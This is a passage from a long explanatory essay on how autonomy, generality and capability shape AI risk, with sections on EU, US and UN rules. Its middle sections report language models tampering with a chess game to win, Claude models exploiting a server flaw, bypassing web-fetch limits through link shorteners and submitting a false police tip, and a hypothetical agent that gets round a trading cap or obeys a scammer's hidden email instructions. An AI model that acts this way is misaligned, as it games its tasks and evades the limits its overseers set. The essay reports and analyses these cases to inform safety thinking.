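Autonomy mostly increases the last two numbers. The system can act faster because it doesn't have to wait for approval, and the person who might have noticed a problem no longer checks each action. The harm per action depends more on what the system is connected to. A thermostat runs unattended for years, but the worst result of a mistake is usually an uncomfortable room. Williams and Yampolskiy point to autonomous weapons as the other extreme, because a machine designed to kill is far more dangerous in an accident than one that does harm only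 when it breaks.

They also draw on the sociologist Charles Perrow's 1984 theory that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in complicated ways and are "tightly coupled", which roughly means that trouble spreads before anyone can contain it. In what he called a normal accident, the operators can't understand the events as they happen. That fits Knight well, since the attempted repair made things worse.

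Other characteristics of a system affect how long a fault lasts. *Surveying Safety-relevant AI Characteristics*, by Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, includes persistence, which means running for a long time without a reset. A persistent system has more time to drift from its specification or meet conditions its designers didn't plan for. The paper also covers whether an operator can halt or correct the system while it runs. A working emergency stop can prevent most of the financial loss even if the system is just as autonomous.

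In *AI Must not be Fully Autonomous*, Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues (2025) argue that risk rises with autonomy. Their scale has three levels: achieving objectives that people set, adapting to changes in the environment, and developing new objectives. They want responsible human oversight of any system at the top level. Knight's software would be at the bottom. They also believe that autonomous weapons at the middle level, without oversight, would be enough to threaten humanity's existence. They thus seem to concede that a system's level matters less than what it can destroy and whether anyone can stop it.

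### Generality makes the uses impossible to list

The developer of a spam filter knows what people will use it for and can test it on last month's email, but the developer of a general-purpose model can't list everything people will ask it to do. Burden and Hernández-Orallo note that the wider the range of tasks a system is good at, the longer it takes to establish that the system is safe.

Testing can miss rare harms even in a system with one job. Suppose each use has the same small chance, p, of causing harm. The chance that n tests find nothing wrong is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after 10,000 tests with no harmful results, a developer can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 uses in 10,000 are harmful. If people use the system ten million times a day, up to about 3,000 of those uses could still be harmful.

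This calculation also assumes that the tests are a random sample of real uses. That is roughly achievable for a spam filter but not for a general-purpose model, because people will invent many of the model's uses after its release. Bengio and colleagues call for fast, broad screening for unknown risks before release, which would help but can't cover tasks that nobody has thought of yet.

A general system can also find an unexpected way to do a familiar task. However strong Stockfish becomes, it can only choose moves in a game. In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous behaviour in AI, asked several language models to win a game against a strong chess engine. The models had almost no chance of winning fairly, but they had access to the computer running the game.

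OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of trials and succeeded in 6%. DeepSeek's R1 tried in 11% and never succeeded. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work.

The tampering depended on both access and generality. Without access to the computer, o1-preview could only have submitted moves. Stockfish could not have tampered even with the same access, because it can only analyse chess.

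The researchers asked for something impossible and left a way to cheat, which is a good reason not to treat 37% as the rate at which o1-preview would cheat in ordinary work. The models are also old by now. But people do give agents tasks that turn out to be impossible as stated, usually without realising it. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of unintended actions by its Claude models. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), the company described most of them as "persistence", meaning working around a restriction instead of stopping when a task couldn't be completed.

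### A false tip to the police

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the incidents into four kinds. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. Exploiting the flaw takes some technical skill, but submitting a form takes almost none.

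On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's small models, was visiting randomly selected web pages, making up an example task for each and then doing it. One page was on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, and Claude filled in the tip form. It claimed to have noticed a person who fitted the description near the street that the page mentioned (The Pulse of NH, *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*). The page hadn't described a suspect (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). Anthropic thinks the model was writing example content and not trying to deceive anyone.

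The tip went to spam, so homicide detectives never received it. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The police called the delay "unacceptable".

Anthropic had instructed Claude never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit anything destructive. This is quite a sensible list of what could go wrong on a random web page, but it didn't include false witness statements or rule out submitting forms.

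The tip depended on Claude's generality, access and autonomy. Its generality let it write something plausible for whatever page came up. It had access to a live police website instead of a copy. Because it acted autonomously, nobody read the form before Claude submitted it. High capability wasn't necessary, and a more capable model might have avoided submitting example text to a murder inquiry.

Anthropic describes the impact of these incidents as minimal. The false tip did have minimal impact, but mainly because it ended up in a spam folder, which officials haven't explained. Claude's behaviour would have been the same if a detective had spent a week looking for the person in the tip.

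Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations and is changing how it trains its models. Cutting access works immediately and doesn't depend on how the model behaves, but better training is still necessary for agents that need the web to do their jobs. For these agents, Bengio and colleagues recommend "least privilege", which means giving an agent only the access its task requires. For example, an agent that only has to read pages shouldn't be able to submit anything.

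### When does more reliable behaviour help?

Burden and Hernández-Orallo consider how capability, generality and a property they call "control" affect risk. They use "control" to mean the reliability of the agent's own behaviour, not whether people control the agent. An agent with a lot of control acts consistently and deliberately. They expect higher capability and generality to increase risk and more control to reduce it, but they give exceptions to all three.

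A very incompetent system can be dangerous because it fails at its job, but people know roughly what to worry about. A more capable system can reach its goal in ways they didn't anticipate, with side effects they didn't think to check for. If it is better than people at a task, they can't fully predict what it will do. For example, you can't predict every move the chess engine Stockfish will make unless you can play as well as it does, although you can be confident that it will beat you.

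Generality can also reduce the risk of harm, because on Burden and Hernández-Orallo's measure, the more general of two equally capable systems reliably handles the easier tasks. But it does worse on the hardest tasks, where failure may be most dangerous.

To illustrate control, they add pits to their grid. The agent can't get out of a pit, and the risk is the probability that it falls into one. Their measure of control is:

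control = H_max − H

Here H is the entropy of the squares that the agent visits, which measures how unpredictable its position is, and H_max is the highest possible value. On a grid of 16 squares, an agent that is equally likely to be on any square has the maximum entropy, log₂ 16 = 4 bits, so its control is 0. If it visits only four squares, equally often, its entropy is log₂ 4 = 2 bits and its control is 4 − 2 = 2 bits. An agent that keeps to a successful route makes fewer random detours, so it should fall into fewer pits.

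Greater control does not always reduce risk, because Burden and Hernández-Orallo average control only over grids where the agent is likely to succeed, but average risk over all grids. An agent could go straight to the goal on most grids and straight into a pit on the rest. It would score well for control, but making it even more consistent on the first group of grids would not keep it out of the pits on the second.

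They also say that reliability makes a system safer only if its goals are compatible with safety. Knight's old function, for example, reliably followed the wrong instructions millions of times.

### One price model, three arrangements

Suppose a company builds a model that predicts whether a share's price will rise or fall over the next hour. The model is right slightly more than half the time. Its accuracy and its range of tasks stay the same throughout this example.

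At first the system only advises a trader. It might give bad forecasts when the market no longer resembles its training data, or the trader might trust it too much. If many traders use it, they might all sell at once. A fault in the data could also make a $50 share appear to cost $5. The trader would probably notice, but if they didn't, and bought $10,000 worth of shares that then fell by 0.5%, they would lose $50.

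The company then connects the model to a program that places orders automatically, at up to ten per second. If the same fault lasts for five minutes, the program can place 3,000 orders of $10,000 each, worth $30 million in total. A fall of 0.5% now costs $150,000. The company no longer has to worry about a tired or overconfident trader, but runaway orders are a new risk. The program's own purchases might also push up prices and cause it to buy more, and rivals might place fake orders to trick it. A cap of $100,000 on its total holdings would stop it after ten orders and limit the loss from the same fall to $500.

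Finally, someone gives a general-purpose agent access to their brokerage account, bank account and email, and asks it to grow their savings before they buy a house in the spring. The agent can call the price model for forecasts, but many of the new hazards have little to do with forecasting. The agent might misjudge how much the owner can afford to lose, use an hourly forecast to choose a six-month investment, or borrow money to invest. It might also follow instructions that a scammer hid in an email and transfer the savings to the scammer.

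The agent might also get around the cap. A cap built into the trading program won't limit orders that the agent places on the broker's website. A cap that the broker enforces would be better, unless the agent can open an account with another broker. This is why Hernández-Orallo and colleagues ask whether a system can change its own inputs and outputs. An agent that can get itself more access may exceed the access that people checked.

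| Arrangement | New hazards | Hazards that shrink | Useful safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model advises a trader | Bad forecasts; too much trust; many traders selling together | | Compare past forecasts with what happened |
| A program trades on its forecasts | Runaway orders; feedback from its own trades; rivals that trick it | Tiredness and overconfidence | A cap on holdings and a working stop button |
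| A general agent calls it | Misunderstood goals; borrowing; fraudulent transfers; ways around the cap | Simple data errors, if the agent checks prices elsewhere | Limits that the bank and broker enforce; approval for transfers |

Safety reviewers who examined only the price model would reach the same conclusion in all three cases. To tell the cases apart, they would need to know what happens to a forecast after the model produces it.

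### Three faulty inferences

How safe a narrow system is depends on what it does, though people often assume that it is safe because it can do only one thing. Narrowness does reduce some risks, since a chess engine can't tamper with files and a developer can test a single job more thoroughly. But a system that only designs poisons or only sends orders to a stock exchange could still do serious harm. Williams and Yampolskiy quote an earlier claim that safety failures in narrow AI are about as important as failures in general cybersecurity, whereas AGI is fundamentally different. Even if that is right, failures in narrow AI could be serious, because cybersecurity failures have shut down hospitals.

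An autonomous system need not be intelligent. Software can run all day without help and without understanding what it is doing, so it may carry on when something is obviously wrong, as Knight's servers did. Software without a mind of its own can still do a lot of damage. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* is sceptical of predictions of an AI catastrophe and sees little evidence that AI agents act of their own volition, but it argues that "software need not be autonomous, much less self aware, to do terrible damage".

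Organisations can also go wrong by exempting a system from safety review because they decide it isn't AI. A strict approval process for AI would probably not have covered Knight's order-routing software or the Morris worm. What counts as AI changes as people get used to a technology, so a program could drop out of review without becoming any safer. It makes more sense for a company to ask how much damage a program could do before somebody stopped it, and to review any program that could do a lot. Software that is AI may then need extra tests, for example of how it behaves on unfamiliar data.

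### A low-risk judgment that needs renewing

The LessWrong post *making sense of the misalignment risk model* describes the three threats covered by Anthropic's August 2026 risk report: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated research and development, and chemical and biological weapons. Misalignment means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A model doesn't have to be misaligned or autonomous to add to the weapons threat, because a person can supply the bad intentions. A low rating for one of these threats is therefore weak evidence about the others.

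The report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from the company's rating of very low in February, according to The Next Web. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected, and that safeguards would probably prevent several kinds of catastrophe.

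Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, written for METR, the nonprofit that made the time-horizon measurements. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of the company's alignment training or safeguards. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They called their review relatively lightweight, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

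Some invented numbers illustrate why the reason matters. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if a model attempts something terrible, is able to do it, and gets past the safeguards:

risk = chance of an attempt × chance that the model is able × chance that safeguards fail

If these chances are 10%, 1% and 50%, the risk is 0.05%. It is this low mainly because the model is unlikely to be able to do it. If a later model has a 20% chance of being able to, and nothing else changes, the risk rises twentyfold, to 1%. In practice the 50% would probably rise too, because a more capable model may be better at avoiding the people and programs that monitor it. If the chance of an attempt had been one in a million, the same increase in ability would have raised the risk much less.

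Kinniment and colleagues found in November that the time horizons of leading models were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, they grow about 1.8-fold in three months and 3.2-fold in six, the shortest and longest intervals between Anthropic's reports. Time horizons don't translate directly into an ability to cause catastrophes, but this growth suggests that a risk judgment based on models' limited capabilities can go out of date before the next report. Anthropic also acknowledges in its report that relevant capabilities might change suddenly as models get larger.

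METR raises a similar concern in its other review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it extensive non-public data. METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, when the models were nearly four months old. At the rate that Kinniment and colleagues measured, that is enough time for the leading models' horizons to double.

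## How do laws decide what is AI, what is general and what is autonomous?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, defines an "AI system" and a "general-purpose AI model" separately. The European Commission has published guidelines on each definition, using chess as an example in both. An older type of chess program is not AI under the guidelines on AI systems. Under those on general-purpose models, a chess model isn't general-purpose even if its developers used ten times the computing power that normally suggests generality. The guidelines are not binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but they are the best available evidence of how the Commission reads it.

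### Is a chess program AI?

The Act's definition of an AI system has seven elements. The table gives the explanations from the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), and the last column applies them to Deep Blue.

| Element | Explanation | Does Deep Blue have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | It runs on hardware and software. Quantum computers count too. | Yes |
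| Autonomy | It acts with some independence from people. | Yes, it chose its own moves |
| Adaptiveness | It may go on learning while in use, but doesn't have to. | No, but it doesn't need to |
| Objectives | It has goals, which developers may or may not have stated. | Yes, a high-scoring position |
| Inference | It works out how to produce its outputs, using AI techniques. | Disputable |
| Outputs | It produces predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. | Yes, a move |
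| Influence | Its outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings. | Yes, the state of the game |

The Act distinguishes AI from other software mainly by whether the system infers how to produce its outputs. According to the Act's recitals (its introductory notes), the definition should not cover software that only carries out rules written by people. A spreadsheet that adds up a column would therefore not count. The two families of techniques that qualify are machine learning and "logic- and knowledge-based approaches", in which a system draws conclusions from facts and rules that human experts have encoded.

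Deep Blue seems to belong to the second family, the logic- and knowledge-based approaches. Its evaluation function contained grandmasters' knowledge, and it chose moves by searching, a method the European Commission lists in that family. But the Commission also classifies a chess program that combines minimax with a heuristic evaluation function as "classical heuristics", one of four categories of software outside the definition. The other three are basic data processing, simple prediction and systems that improve mathematical optimisation.

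Its reason is that such a program can judge positions without first learning from data, and may be less adaptable than a system that learns from experience. The same is true of the logic-based systems that do count as AI. One of the Commission's own examples of AI is an early medical expert system, which draws conclusions from a patient's symptoms using rules that encode doctors' knowledge. It is hard to see why encoding doctors' knowledge would make a program AI if encoding grandmasters' knowledge doesn't. The same document later refers to "certain non-AI medical device expert systems", so apparently some expert systems count as AI and others don't.

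The Commission writes that systems in the four categories "may" fall outside the definition because they infer only in a narrow manner, and that nobody should apply the definition mechanically. But its position on chess programs, the one example that AI researchers have argued about for decades, is close to IBM's 1997 statement that Deep Blue didn't use AI, which Korf rejected.

Stockfish is harder to classify, but it is probably AI under the Act, and would have become so with a software update in 2020. Before that update, it was exactly the kind of program in the Commission's example. It now uses a trained neural network to score positions, so the Commission's explanation that such programs don't learn from data no longer fits. The Commission also excludes some systems that use machine learning to speed up an optimisation, including by supplying "learned approximations, heuristics, or search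 strategies". Stockfish's network is a learned heuristic inside a search, but it changes which moves Stockfish picks. The exclusion covers only improvements in computational performance, not changes in how a system makes decisions.

### Old techniques get the benefit of the doubt

The AI effect appears in the guidelines. In the paragraph on mathematical optimisation, the European Commission writes that some models can infer but still don't go beyond "basic data processing". One indication of this could be that a system "has been used in consolidated manner for many years".

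Linklaters' *EU – Guidance on “AI systems”*, a law firm's commentary, connects this sentence with the idea that AI is "anything computers still can't do", an allusion to a book by the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus. It calls this "hardly a principled basis" for drawing the line. The AI effect is ordinarily just a habit of speech, but here it could affect somebody's legal duties, if only as one indication among others.

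The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, made three criticisms when the guidelines first appeared in February 2025. The version the Commission adopted in July kept the passages the ICCL quoted.

The first criticism concerns logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the probability of something from several facts:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …))

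Suppose a welfare office wants to estimate the probability that an applicant is eligible for a benefit. The x's are facts about the applicant, such as income and number of children, and the b's are weights that a computer adjusts to fit past cases. A sum of 0 in the brackets gives a probability of 50%, and a sum of 2 gives about 88%. Statisticians have used this method for more than half a century.

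The guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate "well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that this exclusion applies only when the method serves an optimisation task, so the Act would still cover a system that uses logistic regression to judge people. Its example is assessing who is eligible for essential public benefits, which the Act treats as a high-risk use. If the exclusion covered every use of logistic regression, a benefits office could avoid the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, due to apply from December 2027, by using that method.

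The ICCL's second criticism is that the guidelines contradict the Act. The recital states that a capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing by enabling "learning, reasoning or modelling", but the Commission describes models that can infer without going beyond basic data processing. Where the two conflict, the recital has more authority because the legislators adopted it.

Third, the ICCL calls some of the Commission's reasoning "bizarre", because it thinks how long people have used a system should be irrelevant. One possible defence is that people usually understand the failures of an old technique better than those of a new one.

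Even so, that would be a reason to set lighter legal duties for old techniques, not to say they aren't AI. An old formula can cause someone to be wrongly refused a benefit as easily as a new one can.

The ICCL objects to the exclusion for simple prediction on similar grounds. The exclusion covers all systems "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if they technically use machine learning. One example is forecasting tomorrow's temperature as the average of last week's. Read literally, the exclusion would also cover a large neural network that forecasts no better than the average, so whether a system counts as AI would depend partly on its capability. The network's developers couldn't know whether they had built an AI system until they compared its forecasts with the average.

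These definitions make hardly any difference to a chess program. The European Commission says the vast majority of AI systems face no requirements under the Act, and its online FAQ gives a figure of 85% from when it was drafting the law. Linklaters describes the Act as "inch wide; mile deep" and expects most heavily regulated uses to need technology that is clearly AI anyway. The welfare office is a fair counterexample, because simple formulas are good enough for many decisions about people.

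### Almost any program is autonomous enough

A program must have some autonomy to count as AI under the Act, but very little is enough. The European Commission excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system that needs somebody to type in the input still qualifies if it generates the output without a person controlling or exactly specifying it. Deep Blue therefore meets this condition, as does a chatbot without tools, which does nothing until someone writes to it.

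Linklaters complains that the autonomy condition describes most software, since programs generally run by themselves once written. Its example is Microsoft Word, which works without continuing intervention from Microsoft. The complaint seems right, so the condition does very little to separate AI from other software.

The Commission also writes that autonomy and inference "go hand in hand", and that a system's capacity to infer is key to bringing about its autonomy. This conflicts with the low bar for autonomy. A thermostat switches the heating on without anyone specifying when, which seems independent enough to meet that bar, but it infers nothing in the Act's sense. The Morris worm kept spreading after its author wanted it to stop, but it only followed rules he had written. If autonomy came from inference, neither would have any. Neither is AI in any case, because the definition requires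 both autonomy and inference, but anyone who used the Commission's account to decide how closely to supervise a program could badly misjudge how much supervision it needs.

The amount of autonomy matters more once the law covers a system. The Commission tells developers to consider it when they design human oversight. The Commission also distinguishes recommendations from decisions by how people use them. A program's suggestion of which job applicant to hire is a recommendation if a manager considers it, but becomes a decision if the company applies it automatically. In the terms used here, applying it automatically changes the program's permitted autonomy but not its abilities.

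The Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission says that the existing definitions are broad enough to cover them and that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model.

### When is a model general-purpose?

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. Companies that put such models on the EU market must document them, have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

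The definition is close to the ordinary meaning of "general-purpose", but a company can't easily check whether its model meets it. How many tasks make a wide range? In the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), the Commission decided that a precise list of tasks wasn't feasible. It proposed an "indicative criterion" with two parts:

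- The developers used more than 10²³ floating-point operations to train the model. A floating-point operation is a single calculation, such as one multiplication.
- The model can generate language, as text or speech, or can turn text into images or video.

The Commission gives a formula for estimating the first number for a standard language model, which BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers*, a summary from the University of Trento, reproduces:

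C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, in the training data. Training a model with one billion parameters takes 10²³ operations if the data has about 17 trillion tokens, because 6 × 10⁹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²³. A model with ten times as many parameters reaches the same number of operations with a tenth as many tokens.

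The formula doesn't account for the content of the text. Training a model on seventeen trillion tokens of chess games would take as many operations as training it on the same amount of varied internet text, but would produce a far narrower model. The Commission concedes that computing power is "an imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities", but chose it because developers can estimate it fairly easily and because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. The Commission may use benchmarks in future.

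The second part of the criterion compensates for some of this. The Commission reasons that models can use the language they generate to communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. It accepts that image and video models are usually narrower, but includes them because they can produce such varied pictures. The Commission added this condition about outputs late. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, its consultation proposal had only a compute threshold, set at just 10²² operations.

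The European Commission then works through some examples:

| Model | Operations in training | Does it meet the criterion? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model with broad training text | 10²⁴ | Yes | Probably |
| Language model that can't do a wide range of tasks | 10²² | No | No |
| Speech transcriber | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
| Music generator that sings lyrics from a prompt | 10²⁴ | Yes | No, if that is all it does well |
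| Chess or video-game player | 10²⁴ | No, because of its outputs | No, if that is all it does well |

The chess player fails both criteria, since it produces the wrong kind of output and can do only a narrow set of tasks. The transcriber produces text and was trained with ten times the necessary computing power, but the Commission still says it isn't general-purpose. Conversely, a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can handle a wide range of tasks. In its summary of the guidelines, the Commission says the criterion is "not an absolute rule".

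So whether a model counts as general depends on its range of tasks, and the number is only a first check. That seems sensible, but a company with a borderline model still has to decide for itself how many tasks make a wide range.

The July 2025 text was still a draft. ArtificialIntelligenceAct.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) explained that it could be formally adopted only after translation into all the EU's languages. According to BioDiritto's summary, the November 2025 version kept the threshold of 10²³ operations, the condition about outputs and the chess example.

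Here is how the chess players from earlier would probably fare under both sets of guidelines:

| Chess player | Is it AI? | Is it general-purpose? |
|---|---|---|
| Deep Blue | No, going by the Commission's example | No |
| Stockfish since 2020 | Probably, because of its trained network | No |
| AlphaZero | Yes, because it learned by reinforcement | No |
| A leading language model that also plays chess | Yes, once it has an interface | Yes |

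The last row mentions an interface because the Act treats a model as a component. The model becomes part of an AI system when someone adds what people need to use it.

### The same number as a measure of capability

The Act also has a stricter category for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model belongs there if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, 100 times the first threshold. The model's developers must then notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous behaviour, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

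Reaching 10²³ operations is a rough sign of how many things a model can do, while reaching 10²⁵ is a rough sign that its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A developer can contest classification under the higher threshold by showing that its model isn't that capable, and the European Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission must also adjust this threshold when technology changes, which it will probably have to do because the capabilities of the most advanced models change over time.

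The European Commission says a model's level of autonomy and its use of tools "can be decisive" when it considers whether to designate the model. Autonomy here requires much more than it does in the definition of an AI system, where answering a typed question was enough.

Only general-purpose models are eligible for this category, so a narrow model can't enter it, however capable it is. The drug-discovery model that proposed toxic molecules would be outside it even if its developers had trained it with 10²⁶ operations. Other laws cover chemical weapons, but the part of the AI Act that deals with the most dangerous models wouldn't apply.

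Under the guidelines, a company that modifies somebody else's model normally takes on the developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the original took 9 × 10²⁴ operations, a company could use up to 3 × 10²⁴ to retrain it without being presumed to be the provider of the result, even though that is thirty times the threshold for a new general-purpose model. The rule is meant to catch modifications that significantly change a model's generality, capabilities or risk, and the guidelines again use computing power as a proxy. This proxy is questionable because a modest amount of retraining can remove a model's safeguards.

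### Weapons rules start from autonomy

The AI Act doesn't apply to systems that are exclusively for military use. The rules for autonomous weapons have developed separately, and they don't address whether the technology is AI, a question that takes up much of the EU's guidelines.

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The rest of the definition, quoted in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023), includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override. The wording has barely changed since 2012. Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed that the new version drops the word "human" before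 "operator", though the directive still defines an operator as a person.

A semi-autonomous weapon can engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. The line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons therefore depends on who chooses the target, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out. The line isn't always sharp because, according to the article, it is unclear how the Pentagon interprets a "group" of targets, which might in theory include a formation that a drone's computer vision has to pick out.

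The definition doesn't mention AI. When the Pentagon released the directive, an official said that "not all autonomous weapon systems will incorporate AI-enabled capabilities" (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*). A missile that uses a neural network to recognise the particular ship an officer chose contains AI but is only semi-autonomous. The Phalanx gun, which American warships have carried since about 1980, is autonomous in its automatic mode, though the original version used no machine learning. Its radar detects an incoming missile, its computer works out from the speed and course whether the missile threatens the ship, and the gun fires without anyone picking the target.

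CNAS (2021), a report from a Washington think tank, describes a predecessor of Phalanx called SAGE, a network that directed American air defence from the late 1950s. SAGE combined signals from many radars, worked out the tracks of approaching aircraft by itself and showed its operators which defences were in range. The operators then ordered the attack, so SAGE was not an autonomous weapon by today's definition. Later it could send updates directly to the defences without a person relaying them. The American military eventually deployed weapons that automated every step of an engagement.

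The Pentagon has long treated such defensive weapons more leniently. Under the 2012 version of the directive, supervised autonomous weapons could defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks that were too fast or too numerous for people to handle, as long as they didn't select humans as targets. The 2023 version extended an exemption from senior review to supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles, again only if they target equipment. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this made it easier to develop an armed robot dog. The review requirement depends on what a weapon may shoot at and whether someone is supervising it, not on how its software works.

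The definition calls a weapon autonomous if it "can" select and engage targets, which describes ability. Just Security paraphrases this as "able and authorized", which adds permission. A Phalanx gun whose crew has switched off the automatic mode is autonomous under the first reading but not the second. The first is probably safer for reviewing a weapon before anyone uses it, since the crew can quickly switch the mode back on. The second is more useful for deciding who was responsible for a particular shot.

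The directive also excludes several kinds of weapon, including mines and cyber weapons. A mine explodes without further intervention, and it is debatable whether it "selects" its victim, but the exclusion means the directive doesn't cover mines either way. Because cyber weapons are excluded too, a military version of the Morris worm would fall outside the directive, however independently it selected its targets.

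The American definition may soon change. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS. CSIS argues for a definition that treats the whole "kill chain", the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system in its own right. If one program picks targets and sends their coordinates to a drone, the drone is only following instructions, so an official who examined only the drone would miss the program that chose the targets.

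### What countries agreed in Geneva

Diplomats have spent more than a decade on the same problem under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty. A 2025 version of their working text describes a lethal autonomous weapon, roughly, as a combination of weapons and other technology that can identify or select a target and engage it without a person intervening in those tasks. Like the Pentagon's definition, this one doesn't require AI. *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’* (Travers, 2026) previewed the November 2026 talks, where governments were to discuss a possible basis for an international instrument.

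At UN talks on 21 November, countries agreed to spend two years developing a pact on autonomous weapons, but did not agree that it would be binding. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that most countries wanted a binding agreement, while the United States and Russia opposed it. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the mandate uses "develop" instead. A group of government experts will draft the text and recommend its legal status, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The UN Secretary-General had wanted countries to conclude a binding treaty by the end of 2026.

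The International Committee of the Red Cross called the outcome a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and restrictions on the rest. AI would matter indirectly under such a treaty, because machine learning can make a weapon harder to predict, but the ban would also cover a crude weapon without AI that fired at anything warm.

### California and New York

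Two American state laws cover the most advanced models, which they define by a combination of properties. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of "frontier models". A frontier model must meet a definition of AI much like the EU's, which includes a varying level of autonomy and the capacity to infer. It must also be a "foundation model", meaning one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Its training, including any later fine-tuning, must have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. That is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk and 1,000 times its threshold for generality.

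Generality is therefore a separate requirement, and computing power serves as a proxy for capability. A chess model would be exempt even if it took 10²⁷ operations to train.

The heaviest duties also depend on the developer's revenue. Only developers with annual revenue above $500 million, counting affiliated companies, have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, so two companies could release identical models and have different duties. The usual justification is that small companies can't afford the paperwork. This is reasonable, but a model is no less dangerous because a small company owns it.

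Autonomy doesn't help to decide which models SB 53 covers, beyond that undemanding phrase in the definition of AI. It reappears in the description of what developers have to guard against. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of one of these kinds:

- The model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
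- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first kind needs no autonomy, since a person supplies the intention and does the work. The other two are about a model acting by itself. Autonomy seems better placed here than in the definition of AI, because here it is tied to a particular harm.

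New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as California's law and, after amendments, the same revenue limit. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 applied instead to developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing power. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, while New York gives them 72 hours.

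The table compares the properties that matter under each set of rules.

| Rules | Must it be AI? | Does generality matter? | Does capability matter? | Does autonomy matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act: AI systems | Yes | No | Barely | Yes, but a little is enough |
| AI Act: general-purpose models | Yes | Yes, with 10²³ operations as a first check | Only as competence at many tasks | No |
| AI Act: systemic risk | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 10²⁵ operations as a first check | It can, when the Commission designates a model |
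| Directive 3000.09 | No | No | No | Yes, in choosing and attacking targets |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, through the threshold of 10²⁶ operations | In SB 53, mainly in the list of risks |

Knight Capital's trading software wouldn't fit any row, since it followed rules that people had written and wasn't a weapon. The Securities and Exchange Commission still fined Knight $12 million for breaking a rule that requires brokers to control the risks of the orders they send to an exchange. The rule applies whether a clerk, a fixed program or a language model produces the orders.

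## Can safety limits target one property at a time?

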